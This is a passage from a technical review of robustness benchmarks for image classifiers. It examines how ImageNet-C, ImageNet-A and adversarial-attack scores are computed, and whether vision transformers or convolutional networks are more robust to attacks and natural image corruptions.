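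ImageNet-C scores from RobustART and from Liu and colleagues' benchmark should not be compared directly. Both papers define the score in the same way, but RobustART reports 41.4 for a normally trained ResNet-50, while Liu and colleagues report 23.3. The two models have almost equal clean accuracy (76.3% and 75.9%), and a difference in training seems unlikely to explain the 18-point gap. One possible explanation is that RobustART's figures leave out the division by AlexNet's errors.

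RobustART's metrics also treat clean accuracy differently. AR divides it out but $1 - \mathrm{mCE}$ does not, so a more accurate network starts with an advantage on ImageNet-C that it doesn't have under attack. This difference in scoring may explain part of any gap between a network's adversarial and natural rankings.

ImageNet-P tests stability. It turns each validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames with small successive changes. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability for perturbation type $p$ is the share of steps at which the network's answer changes:

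$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big].$$

For random noise, where the frames have no natural order, the metric compares each frame with the clean first frame. RobustART averages the rate of changed answers over the perturbation types and reports it as a negative number, so the standard ViT-B/16's score of −0.099 means its answer changed in about one comparison in ten. The formula does not use the correct label, so a network that always gave the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

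ImageNet-A consists of real, unaltered photographs of ImageNet classes. Its creators collected images, removed those that ResNet-50 classifiers got right, and kept visually clear examples of the rest. The score is ordinary accuracy. In ARES-Bench, the normally trained ResNet-50 scores 0.1% on this set, while VGG-19, which is less accurate on clean images, scores 2.4%. RobustART's ResNet-50, which has the same architecture but separately trained weights, scores 2.1%. The selection therefore lowers the score of one particular set of weights most, but other ResNets probably share some of its mistakes, so the set is a poor basis for claiming that another family is more robust than ResNets.

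ImageNet-O has the same bias. It contains images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them. No label is correct, so the benchmark instead tests whether a network is less confident on these images than on normal ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a confidence threshold can flag most of these images without also flagging many normal ones.

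ARES-Bench adds several other sets. ObjectNet varies backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and ImageNet-V shows objects from viewpoints chosen to cause errors. ImageNet-R has art and cartoons, ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of photographs. Liu and colleagues average the results on these and the other sets into one natural robustness figure, but three of the ten sets, including the standard validation set, contain ordinary images.

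The ranking of the normally trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S depends on which test sets are included. Over all ten sets, ResNet-50 leads 34.1 to 34.0. Without the three ordinary sets, ViT-S leads 17.8 to 17.1. If ImageNet-A is also removed, ResNet-50 leads again, 19.9 to 19.3. The two networks therefore seem about equally robust to natural noise.

### Rankings that reverse

Tang and colleagues found that changing the attack, or the size or norm of its budget, can reverse robustness rankings even with the architectures and training held fixed. Under PGD, DeiT is more robust than ResNeXt (a variant of ResNet) at a budget of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViT is more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. In the EfficientNet family, larger networks do better under PGD with $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budgets and worse with $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

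If the ranking reverses when the budget changes, both rankings can be correct, because one network may withstand very small changes on more images while another withstands larger changes on more images. If it reverses when only the attack changes, with the same budget and norm, at least one attack must be missing adversarial examples. In the ViT comparison, AutoAttack is much stronger than FGSM, so its ranking deserves more trust.

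Scores from transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial images on one network and shows them to another, can also mislead. Tang and colleagues found that networks mostly withstood images computed on other kinds of architecture better than images computed on their own kind. A benchmark that generated all its images on ResNets would therefore tend to overstate the robustness of transformers.

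The perturbation budget used in training can also reverse the ranking of defended networks. Liu and colleagues compared two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152. The one they trained at 4/255 scored 46.7% at that budget, against 41.0% for a version with denoising layers, which its developers had trained at a larger budget. At 8/255 the order reversed. Testing at only one of these budgets would have hidden the trade-off.

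### Robustness curves

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues report a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. For each image, they use binary search to find the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds. If the search covers budgets from 0 to 16/255, the first attack uses 8/255, and the next uses 4/255 if the first succeeds or 12/255 if it fails. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so eight attempts narrow it to 1/16 of a brightness step.

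If $d_i$ is the smallest successful budget for image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ for images that the network misclassifies when clean, the curve is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[d_i > \epsilon].$$

The curve of robust accuracy against the budget $\epsilon$ starts at clean accuracy, where $\epsilon$ is zero, and never rises as $\epsilon$ grows. AR at any budget is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. One search per image gives the whole curve, which replaces a separate test at each budget and shows where two networks' curves cross.

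Curves are especially useful for undefended networks, whose differences show up only at very small budgets. But a curve is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it, and when two curves cross, the ranking depends on which budgets the reader considers important.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve both problems with minimum-norm attacks, which search directly for the smallest change that causes an error instead of testing one budget after another. For each image, it uses the smallest change that any attack in a pool can find. Su and colleagues also measured the smallest change in 2018, but with weaker attacks.

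Running the whole pool of attacks takes a lot of compute, so a greedy algorithm builds smaller ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per query. The ensembles were chosen using 17 defended models and tested on 13 others.

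With 12,000 queries, the ensemble came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best curve found by the whole pool on 10 of the 13 models under $\ell_\infty$, 12 under $\ell_2$ and all 13 under $\ell_1$. This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the attacks in the pool define the best curve. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from about ten budgets per model. At AutoAttack's standard budget, the ensemble matched or beat it on all 13 models under $\ell_2$, but on only five under $\ell_\infty$. The pool relies entirely on gradients, so AutoAttack remains safer for a network whose gradients may be misleading.

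Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which ranks models without requiring a choice of budget. They construct an imaginary best model that, on each image, is as robust as the most robust real model in the comparison. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this ideal curve. On ImageNet, the model with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranks fourth on the index. When they ranked the ten ImageNet models by AutoAttack across a range of budgets, every model moved by at least two places.

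The index removes the need to choose a single budget, but it still depends on a less visible choice about how to weight budgets. Area gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the ideal model fails. One model that withstands very large changes therefore extends the range and makes large budgets count for more. The index also changes when new models join the pool. It summarizes a curve reasonably well, but two models whose curves cross can have the same area and suit different uses.

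### Sampling error

Strong attacks are slow, so benchmarks often run them on a sample. ARES-Bench attacks 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images. If the true robust accuracy is $p$ and the sample has $n$ images, the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A robust accuracy of 60% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.5 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. The most robust networks in ARES-Bench are Swin-L, with 62.3%, and ConvNeXt-L, with 60.1%. If each score came from a separate sample, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, as large as the difference. Scionis and colleagues also use 1,000 images, and their top ImageNet model at 4/255 leads the next by 0.1 points, or one image. Some of the rank changes they report are probably due to chance.

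A comparison of two networks can be more precise when both are tested on the same images, because an easy sample raises both scores and most of that effect cancels out in the difference. Liu and colleagues probably used one sample for all networks. Of their 19 adversarially trained networks, 17 have higher clean accuracy on the sample than on the full validation set, as one would expect if all were tested on the same slightly easy images.

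A paired test uses this by counting only the images on which two networks disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only Swin-L classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only ConvNeXt-L does. The difference in robust accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. The reported scores imply that $b - c = 22$. If the networks disagree on 100 images (61 against 39), the standard error is 1.0 point, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If they disagree on 300 (161 against 139), the standard error is 1.7 points, and chance could easily explain the result. ARES-Bench reports neither error bars nor the number of disagreements, so Swin-L's lead is uncertain. Publishing the result for each image would let readers run this test.

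RobustART's figures are consistent with attacks on all 50,000 test images. If so, the standard error of the 0.8-point gap between the two undefended ViTs is only about 0.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to come from the choice of images. But no test on images can measure how much retraining the same networks would change the scores.

### Random changes instead of attacks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, score the probability that a network stays correct when the change is random. For an image $x$ with label $y$, probabilistic robustness at radius $\gamma$ is

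$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big],$$

where $\delta$ is a random change within the radius, usually uniform. They estimate it from 100 random changes per image and average over the images that the network classifies correctly when clean. A stricter score counts the share of those images for which the probability is above a threshold such as 99%. A hundred samples are too few for that threshold, though. If random changes cause an error 2% of the time, the image still has about a 40% chance of passing with at most one error.

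Random changes are far less harmful than adversarial ones. A normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored zero under AutoAttack at 8/255, but kept 97.6% of its correct answers under random changes of the same size. The score under random changes is therefore useful for comparing undefended networks, whose AutoAttack scores don't differ at such a budget. The benchmark's normally trained vision transformers also scored zero under AutoAttack, but with random changes of up to 0.12 of the brightness range, they scored between 73.2% and 88.1%, while ResNet-18 scored 47.1%. Only the transformers had been pre-trained, so the difference can't be credited to architecture alone.

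PRBench's main conclusion, that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", depends partly on the score's denominator, which includes only the images a network classifies correctly when clean. With PGD adversarial training, ResNet-18's score at a radius of 8/255 rises from 97.6% to 99.6%, but its clean accuracy falls from 94.9% to 83.8%. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly when clean and keeps correct under random changes, which is 92.6% with normal training and 83.5% with adversarial training. At the larger radius of 0.08, adversarial training is ahead on this measure too, by 82.1% to 72.3%.

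Zhang and colleagues leave out misclassified images because, they argue, a stable wrong answer is not robustness. That is a good reason not to count such an image as a success, but counting it as a failure would also address their concern, and the score would then reflect any loss of accuracy.

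## Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Careful studies reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they compare different networks under different conditions. Without a defence, ViT-style transformers withstand very small adversarial changes somewhat better than most CNNs, but both fail completely against the larger changes that researchers use to test defences. On natural noise, well-trained transformers beat ResNets, but newer CNNs such as ConvNeXt do about as well as transformers and sometimes better.

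### Attacks on undefended networks

In RobustART, where all networks had nearly the same light training recipe, transformers did best under attack. Tang and colleagues list ViTAE-S, ViT-B/32, DeiT-B, ViT-B/16 and ViTAE-T as the five most robust networks under AutoAttack. (T, S, B and L stand for tiny, small, base and large, and a final number is the width of each patch in pixels. ViTAE is a transformer with some CNN-like features.) When they combined all their attacks, an MLP-Mixer came fifth. No CNN reached the top five on either measure.

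At the smallest budgets, ViT-B/16 keeps 22.3% of its correct answers under the combined attacks, while WideResNet-101-2, a ResNet with wider layers, keeps 9.6%. RepVGG-B3, a CNN with almost the same size and clean accuracy as the WideResNet, keeps 4.1%, so robustness also varies a good deal among CNNs.

ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy with this recipe, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50, and this score can make a less accurate network look more robust than it is. But ViT-B/16 still leads when all images are counted, keeping 14.8% correct compared with at most 9.6% for WideResNet-101-2. It also keeps its lead with better training, as 14.0% stay correct with the tuned recipe.

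In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) concluded the opposite, that transformers offer no additional security. They attacked ViTs, ordinary ResNets and BiT models, which are ResNets pre-trained on a much larger image collection. All seven of their ImageNet networks scored zero under PGD and three other strong attacks. However, their perturbation budget was 0.062, or nearly 16/255, about 32 times the smallest budget in RobustART. ViT-B/16 also scores zero in RobustART at 8/255, so the two sets of measurements agree.

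Liu and colleagues also attribute this conflict to the different budgets. Tang and colleagues attribute it to unequal training, since most earlier studies used strong augmentation for transformers but not for CNNs. Unequal training matters a great deal for natural noise, but it can't explain why every network scored zero.

Measured robustness depends on the type of attack as well as its budget. Under the one-step FGSM attack, Mahmood and colleagues measured accuracies of 60.9% for their largest BiT model, 27.9% for a ViT-L/16 and 18.1% for ResNet-152. Judged by this attack alone, the BiT model, a CNN, would look far more robust than the transformer.

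Bai and colleagues compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, DeiT-S, and found the transformer more robust only at the smaller of two attack budgets. At a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, AutoAttack left ResNet-50 with 17.8% robust accuracy and DeiT-S with 22.1%. At 4/255, both had 0%. Clean accuracy cannot explain the 4.3-point gap at the smaller budget, because it is almost equal for the two networks, and the gap is far larger than sampling error on 50,000 images could produce.

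Their training recipes still differed, because only DeiT-S used strong augmentation. Tang and colleagues found that augmentation lowers robustness to their combined attacks in most cases, so this may well have put DeiT-S at a disadvantage. But Bai and colleagues did not repeat the small-budget attack with matched recipes, so the comparison has no direct control.

"Transformer" is also too broad a category here. In RobustART, Swin behaves like a CNN in that it is less robust than ViT to attacks but more robust to natural noise. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Swin uses local windows and multiple scales. In Liu and colleagues' robustness curves, Swin-B and two other newer transformers, XCiT-L and T2T-24, similarly tend to lose accuracy faster than ViT-L as the attack budget grows. However, they start from much higher clean accuracy (82.4% to 83.4%, against 75.2% for ViT-L), which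 may again explain some of the difference.

Tang and colleagues rank Mixers above CNNs under attack even though Mixers have no self-attention, so self-attention is probably not necessary for the ViTs' advantage under small-budget attacks. Like ViTs, Mixers take patches as input and mix information across the whole image from early layers. But in RobustART both were also trained with AdamW and have low clean accuracy, so the benchmark cannot separate these possible explanations for the advantage.

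### Attacks transferred between families

Mahmood and colleagues also measured how often transfer attacks succeed between pairs of networks, using 1,000 clean images that both networks classified correctly. They tried three attacks for each pair and reported the highest success rate.

On ImageNet, attacks computed on a BiT ResNet-50 succeeded against ViT-L/16 only 11.8% of the time, while attacks computed on ViT-L/16 succeeded against the ResNet 34.3% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 5.7% and 42.5%. Attacks usually transferred better within a model family, but those between two BiT models on ImageNet succeeded only 28% and 24.9% of the time.

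ViTs were also the most resistant to transferred attacks in Liu and colleagues' tests of undefended networks, which used a perturbation size of 8/255. Attacks computed on ConvNeXt transferred best to other networks, so transformers will be less resistant to them than to attacks computed on an old ResNet.

A network's resistance to attacks transferred from another network depends partly on how much their gradients differ, so it is a poor measure of intrinsic robustness. Mahmood and colleagues tested this by combining a ViT and a BiT model in one system. The system resisted attackers who could not see the weights, but an attack that blended the gradients of both networks defeated it.

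### Adversarial training and patch attacks

Since both of their networks failed completely at 4/255, Bai and colleagues adversarially trained them at that budget, using a one-step attack to save computation. These are the results, including a ResNet-50 in which they replaced the ReLU activation function with DeiT's GELU:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
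| ResNet-50, ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S, GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The transformer's lead of 9.1 points under AutoAttack disappears when the CNN uses GELU, a smoother activation function. This is strong evidence that self-attention did not cause the gap, but only for defended networks. Bai and colleagues did not test an undefended ResNet-50 with GELU at the budget of 0.001, so GELU may not close the smaller gap there. Their conclusion that CNNs can match transformers under attack is therefore mainly about how well the two architectures work with adversarial training.

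Another test used the Texture Patch Attack, which pastes textured patches over an image, four by default. The patches can cover at most 10% of the image, but there is no limit on how much they change the pixels they cover. The attack gives informative scores even for undefended networks, with ResNet-50 keeping 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S keeping 47.7%.

This 28-point gap seems to come mostly from training rather than architecture. DeiT-S was trained with CutMix, so it had already seen many images with foreign patches in them. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with CutMix too, it reached 49.1%. Adding RandAugment raised this to 52.4%, and with ten patches this version still led DeiT-S, by 34.5% to 28.9%. With all three of DeiT-S's augmentations (RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix), ResNet-50 scored 48.6%, so the networks were about equal when their augmentation was the same.

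### Natural noise and ResNets

On natural noise, RobustART and Bai and colleagues disagree. All of RobustART's five best networks on ImageNet-C are CNNs, with ResNeXt-101 first. ResNet-50 scores 41.4, ViT-B/16 30.0 and Mixer-B/16 26.6. Swin-B is first on ImageNet-A, but Tang and colleagues conclude that CNNs are the most robust family on natural noise, followed by transformers and then Mixers.

Bai and colleagues found that the transformer performed clearly better. The table gives their results for networks trained for 100 epochs. A lower ImageNet-C error is better.

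| Network and recipe | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, own recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the best training recipe closed 57% of the gap between ResNets and transformers on ImageNet-C, 53% on Stylized-ImageNet and 34% on ImageNet-A, which already disadvantages ResNets because its images were chosen for being ones that ResNet-50s get wrong. Training therefore accounts for about half of the original difference, and the architecture could account for the rest. Bai and colleagues conclude that training differences are not the key to the gap, which understates the effect of training.

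They looked for the rest of the cause in two further experiments. One used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S had an ImageNet-C error of 54.2, worse than its teacher's 48.0. A DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 reached 49.3, better than its teacher's 55.6. In both cases, the student's robustness depended on its own architecture rather than its teacher's.

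In the other experiment, Bai and colleagues fed the output of a ResNet-18 block into a very small DeiT, creating a hybrid with about 21 million weights. Trained with DeiT's recipe, it beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than the pure transformer. They took this as evidence that self-attention-like architecture is essential. However, the hybrid gained whole transformer blocks, which differ from a ResNet in other ways besides self-attention.

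After 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, 7.5 on ImageNet-C and 5.6 on Stylized-ImageNet, but it also had higher clean accuracy. It led the much larger ResNet-101, which had similar clean accuracy, by only 1.6, 3.0 and 3.2 points. Bai and colleagues describe transformers as "truly much more robust" on such images, but the margins over ResNet-101 are too small to justify that description.

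The training recipe explains much of the conflict with RobustART. RobustART's light augmentation, which consists of random crops, flips and colour changes, suits a ResNet better than a transformer. When Tang and colleagues used the tuned recipe for ViT-B/16, its ImageNet-C score rose from 30.0 to 41.5, about the same as the 41.4 of a ResNet-50 trained with light augmentation. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K had a larger effect, raising ViT-B/16 from 29.9 to 50.2 but ResNet-50 only from 41.4 to 42.7. This turned the transformer's 11.5-point deficit into a 7.5-point lead. By the measure used in the earlier invented example, the interaction between architecture and pre-training is 19 points.

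ResNet-50's error of 57.9 in Bai and colleagues' results corresponds to a score of 42.1, close to its 41.4 in RobustART, so the two studies seem to use the same scale. On that scale, DeiT-S scores 52.0 without any pre-training, about ten points more than the larger ViT-B/16 with the tuned recipe. This gap is still unexplained, but two recipes can evidently produce very different robustness in the same kind of transformer, even when both suit it well.

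### CNNs with design features from transformers

Transformers differ from ResNets in more than self-attention. They process the image in large patches, combine information over long distances and have fewer normalisation and activation layers. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built ResNets with these other features but without self-attention. Two of the four authors had also worked on the earlier comparison of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, and the new paper argues against its conclusion about self-attention.

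They trained all the networks of this size with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and kept the computation per image close to that of DeiT-S. They started from four variants of the ResNet block, all with depthwise convolutions, in which each filter processes only one channel of the layer's input. These blocks alone raised clean accuracy to about the level of DeiT-S, but the networks were less robust, with ImageNet-C errors between 47.7 and 50.1, against 42.8 for DeiT-S.

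Wang and colleagues then made three changes to each variant:

- They replaced the usual first layers with one that cuts the image into separate patches. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels lowered the ImageNet-C error by 4.0 to 5.8 points, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points.
- They enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 to as much as 13 by 13. Robustness generally improved, with smaller gains at the largest sizes.
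- They kept one normalisation layer and one activation layer in each block instead of three of each. In the variant that became the most robust, this lowered the ImageNet-C error from 47.9 to 45.0.

With all three changes, every variant beat DeiT-S on all four test sets of natural noise. This table shows the strongest one.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
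|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2 | 9.9% | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 | 16.2% | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Modified ResNet | 79.2% | 40.9 | 20.2% | 48.7% | 35.2% |

When distilled with DeiT-S as the teacher, the modified networks became more robust than DeiT-S, while the unmodified variants did not. ResNet-50's failure to learn DeiT-S's robustness was therefore a limitation of that particular CNN.

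These results show that a CNN doesn't need self-attention to be as robust as DeiT-S on these four sets, but they don't rule out that self-attention contributes to robustness, because Wang and colleagues did not remove it from a transformer while keeping everything else the same. They also did not test on ImageNet-A or against adversarial attacks. They seem to have chosen which layers to remove by looking at the same test sets, which favours the modified ResNets, although the 6.8-point lead on ImageNet-R is probably too large to come from that alone.

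ConvNeXt has several of the same features, and in ARES-Bench it leads on natural noise under normal training. Liu and colleagues report an average of 51.0 over ten test sets for ConvNeXt-L. Even ConvNeXt-S, with 48 million weights, averages 47.7, more than any normally trained transformer in the benchmark. The best of those transformers, XCiT-L, has 180 million weights and averages 47.1. ConvNeXt-S still leads XCiT-L, by 33.3 to 32.7, when the three sets of ordinary images are excluded.

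ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S are the most closely matched pair in the benchmark, with nearly equal size and the same clean accuracy of 83.2%. ConvNeXt-S is ahead on five of the seven shifted sets, including ImageNet-C (50.5 to 45.1). Swin-S is ahead on ImageNet-A (33.0% to 31.3%) and on objects from unusual viewpoints (19.3% to 17.8%).

Among older networks in the same benchmark, whether transformers look more robust than CNNs depends on which models are compared. The normally trained ViT-B averages 35.8, slightly below ResNet-152 at 38.0, while Swin-S averages 45.8, well above both.

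Liu and colleagues credit modern CNNs' robustness to patch input, larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers, rather than to self-attention. They cite Wang and colleagues for this and did not test the features separately. Patch input is the least convincing part of the explanation, because ConvNeXt uses patches of only 4 by 4 pixels, and patches of that size slightly increased ImageNet-C error in three of Wang and colleagues' four variants.

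### Large pre-trained networks

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, reject training both families with the same recipe. They argue that this can harm one family's performance, which makes the result of little use to someone choosing a network. They also object to matching networks by their number of weights. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have a little over 300 million weights, but ViT-L/16, which uses smaller patches, needs about four times as much computation and is more accurate.

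They therefore compared published networks, all with pre-training on ImageNet-21K and each with its own recipe. These are some of their accuracies:

| Network | Weights | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 52.6% | 62.5% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 87 million | 49.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 million | 58.2% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 195 million | 59.5% | 64.2% | 48.9% |
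| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 47.1% | 61.5% | 46.0% |

Pinto and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner". ConvNeXt is slightly more accurate, as the base version beats Swin-B on all three sets and the large version beats Swin-L on two. The order varies more on their other tests, such as whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The pre-trained networks in ARES-Bench are also close. ConvNeXt-L and ViT-L both average 57.4, and Swin-L averages 56.9.

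Differences of a few points between published networks are unreliable, however. When Pinto and colleagues changed how they prepared the input images, a BiT ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A rose from 11.0% to 26.9%. Their ViT-B/16 scored 24.2% on the same set, while Liu and colleagues measured 44.5% for a ViT-B that also had ImageNet-21K pre-training. The two studies may have used different weights, image preparation or both. The gap between these two ViT-B results is much larger than the gap between ConvNeXt and Swin.

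Pinto and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for transformers' robustness, that self-attention might help a network rely on whole objects instead of simple local clues because it connects distant parts of an image. They fine-tuned networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. When they then randomised one half at a time, every network kept at least 95.7% accuracy with random photographs but fell to about 50%, which is chance, with random digits. Both CNNs and transformers had learned the easy digit and largely ignored the photograph.

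Two other tests gave mixed results. Pinto and colleagues replaced the background of an object with one from either the same class or a random other class. Accuracy was lower with the other-class backgrounds, by 2.9 to 3.6 points for ConvNeXts and by 4.0 to 4.5 points for ViTs and Swins. When they gave an object the texture of another class, ViT-L/16 did best by a wide margin, with 47.2%, but Swin-L scored only 30.1%, less than ConvNeXt-L's 35.2%. Swin also uses self-attention, so its low score suggests that self-attention alone doesn't protect a network from misleading textures.

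The choice of score can also exaggerate the gap between families. On ImageNet-O, the set of images from unknown classes, a BiT ResNet-50 scores 23.3 and ViT-L/16 scores 64.6 on the area under the precision-recall curve. This score depends on the proportion of unknown images, which was one in six. Pinto and colleagues prefer a score that doesn't depend on it: the probability that a network is less certain about a random unknown image than about a random normal one. On that measure, the ResNet scores 65.2% and ViT-L/16 scores 90.6%, while ConvNeXt-XL, a convolutional network, scores 90.0%.

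When one image in six is unknown, random guessing gives a precision-recall score of about 17. RobustART reports 18.5 for ViT-B/16 and 17.6 for Mixer-B/16. If it used the same proportion of unknown images, both networks did barely better than chance, and their ranking on this set means little.

In a larger survey, *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, Rahman and Lee (2023) tested 58 networks, including hybrids and Mixers. They call their training setup unified, but they used ready-made weights for most of the networks, so training differs throughout and the survey adds less than its size suggests. The transformer MViTv2 did best on ImageNet-A, and the CNN EfficientNetV2 did best on ImageNet-Sketch. Rahman and Lee also cite Mahmood and colleagues as finding transformers robust to adversarial examples, but Mahmood and colleagues concluded the opposite.

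### Which disagreements remain

The main comparisons differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Networks and sizes | Recipe | Test or budget | Training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | ViTs, BiTs and ResNets of unequal size | Separate | Nearly 16/255 on ImageNet | Normal, with pre-training for ViTs and BiTs | No difference under strong attacks |
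| Tang and colleagues | 49 networks of many sizes | Shared, light | Attacks from 0.5/255 | Normal | Transformers ahead |
| Tang and colleagues | Same 49 networks | Shared, light | Natural noise | Normal | CNNs ahead |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50 (25 million weights), DeiT-S (22 million) | Separate | 0.001 | Normal | DeiT-S ahead |
| Bai and colleagues | Same pair, with GELU in ResNet-50 | Separate | 4/255 | Adversarial | Equal |
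| Bai and colleagues | Same pair | Best found for ResNet-50 | Natural noise | Normal | DeiT-S ahead |
| Wang and colleagues | Modified ResNets and DeiT-S, similar computation | Shared, 300 epochs | Natural noise | Normal | Modified ResNets ahead |
| Pinto and colleagues | ConvNeXt, BiT, ViT and Swin, 25 to 936 million weights | Separate | Natural noise | Pre-training | No clear winner |
| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt (48 to 189 million weights) and transformers (20 to 290 million) | Separate | Natural noise | Normal | ConvNeXt ahead |

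Differences in budget fully explain the conflicting results of Mahmood and Tang. Differences in training recipe explain why CNNs beat ViTs on natural noise in RobustART, but not why DeiT-S did so much better elsewhere. The remaining reversals on natural noise come mainly from the choice of CNN. DeiT-S beat a ResNet from 2015, while the later studies used CNNs with features taken from transformers.

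It is still unclear how the strongest networks rank on natural noise. In CNS-Bench, for example, ConvNeXt did better than a baseline ViT but worse than DeiT3. The studies in the table date from 2021 to 2023, and none includes a state-space network such as Mamba, which processes image patches in sequence and carries a compressed memory from each patch to the next.

It is still unclear why undefended ViTs withstand very small adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks do. Bai and colleagues compared models with matched accuracy but different training recipes, while Tang and colleagues used nearly the same recipe for models that differed in accuracy. A better test would be to train a ViT and a ConvNeXt to equal clean accuracy with the same recipe, then compare their robustness across the full range of perturbation sizes below 1/255.

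## Which features of an architecture affect robustness?

Comparing families of networks rarely shows which design choice matters, so researchers have also varied single choices, such as depth, filter size or activation function, across large sets of similar CNNs. Most of these choices change robust accuracy by a few percentage points. Some seem to have different effects in normally trained and adversarially trained networks, so results from one kind of training may not hold for the other.

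### Subnetworks of a supernet, with normal training

For RobustART, Tang and colleagues trained three supernets without any defence: a MobileNetV3, a ResNet made of basic blocks (two 3 by 3 convolutions) and a ResNet made of bottleneck blocks (a 3 by 3 convolution between two 1 by 1 convolutions). To draw a subnetwork, they chose settings such as the input size, the filter sizes and the number of layers in each stage (a group of layers that work at the same resolution), and used only the matching part of the supernet's weights.

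They drew 600 subnetworks to study overall size. For the other 600, they varied one of four factors at a time and fixed the rest, with 50 subnetworks for each factor in each supernet. They report these trends:

- **Size.** Larger subnetworks withstood attacks better in the two ResNet supernets, but not in MobileNetV3. They also did better on natural noise. Size had no clear effect on system noise.
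- **Depth of the last stage.** Adding layers to the last stage improved adversarial robustness in all three supernets. Depth in other stages, and total depth, had no clear effect.
- **Filter size.** Subnetworks with larger filters overall were more robust to attack, but filter size in any single stage made no visible difference.
- **Input size.** Subnetworks that took larger images were less robust to attack in all three supernets.

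They highlight no finding for the fourth factor, the expand ratio, which sets how much a block widens internally. They give the direction of each trend but not its size, so it is hard to tell which factor matters most.

The 49 standard architectures mostly follow these trends. Larger networks were more robust in most families, but not consistently in MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 or ShuffleNetV2, which are lightweight designs. In the EfficientNets, larger networks were less robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Tang and colleagues suspect the reason is input size, which grows from 224 pixels for B0 to 260 for B2.

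The results under other norms support this explanation. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can make a larger total change to a larger image, but an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ attacker has a fixed total to spread over more pixels. Larger inputs should therefore make $\ell_\infty$ attacks easier and $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks harder, and larger EfficientNets did better under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. If this explanation is right, the effect of input size comes partly from how the attack budget is defined.

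Some of the trends could also arise because the subnetworks share weights. For example, the later layers of a stage are used only in the deeper subnetworks, so they may get less training than the earlier layers. Training a few subnetworks separately and checking whether their ranking stays the same would show how much this matters.

### Every cell in NAS-Bench-201, with normal training

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested the robustness of every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small CNNs, each with its own weights.

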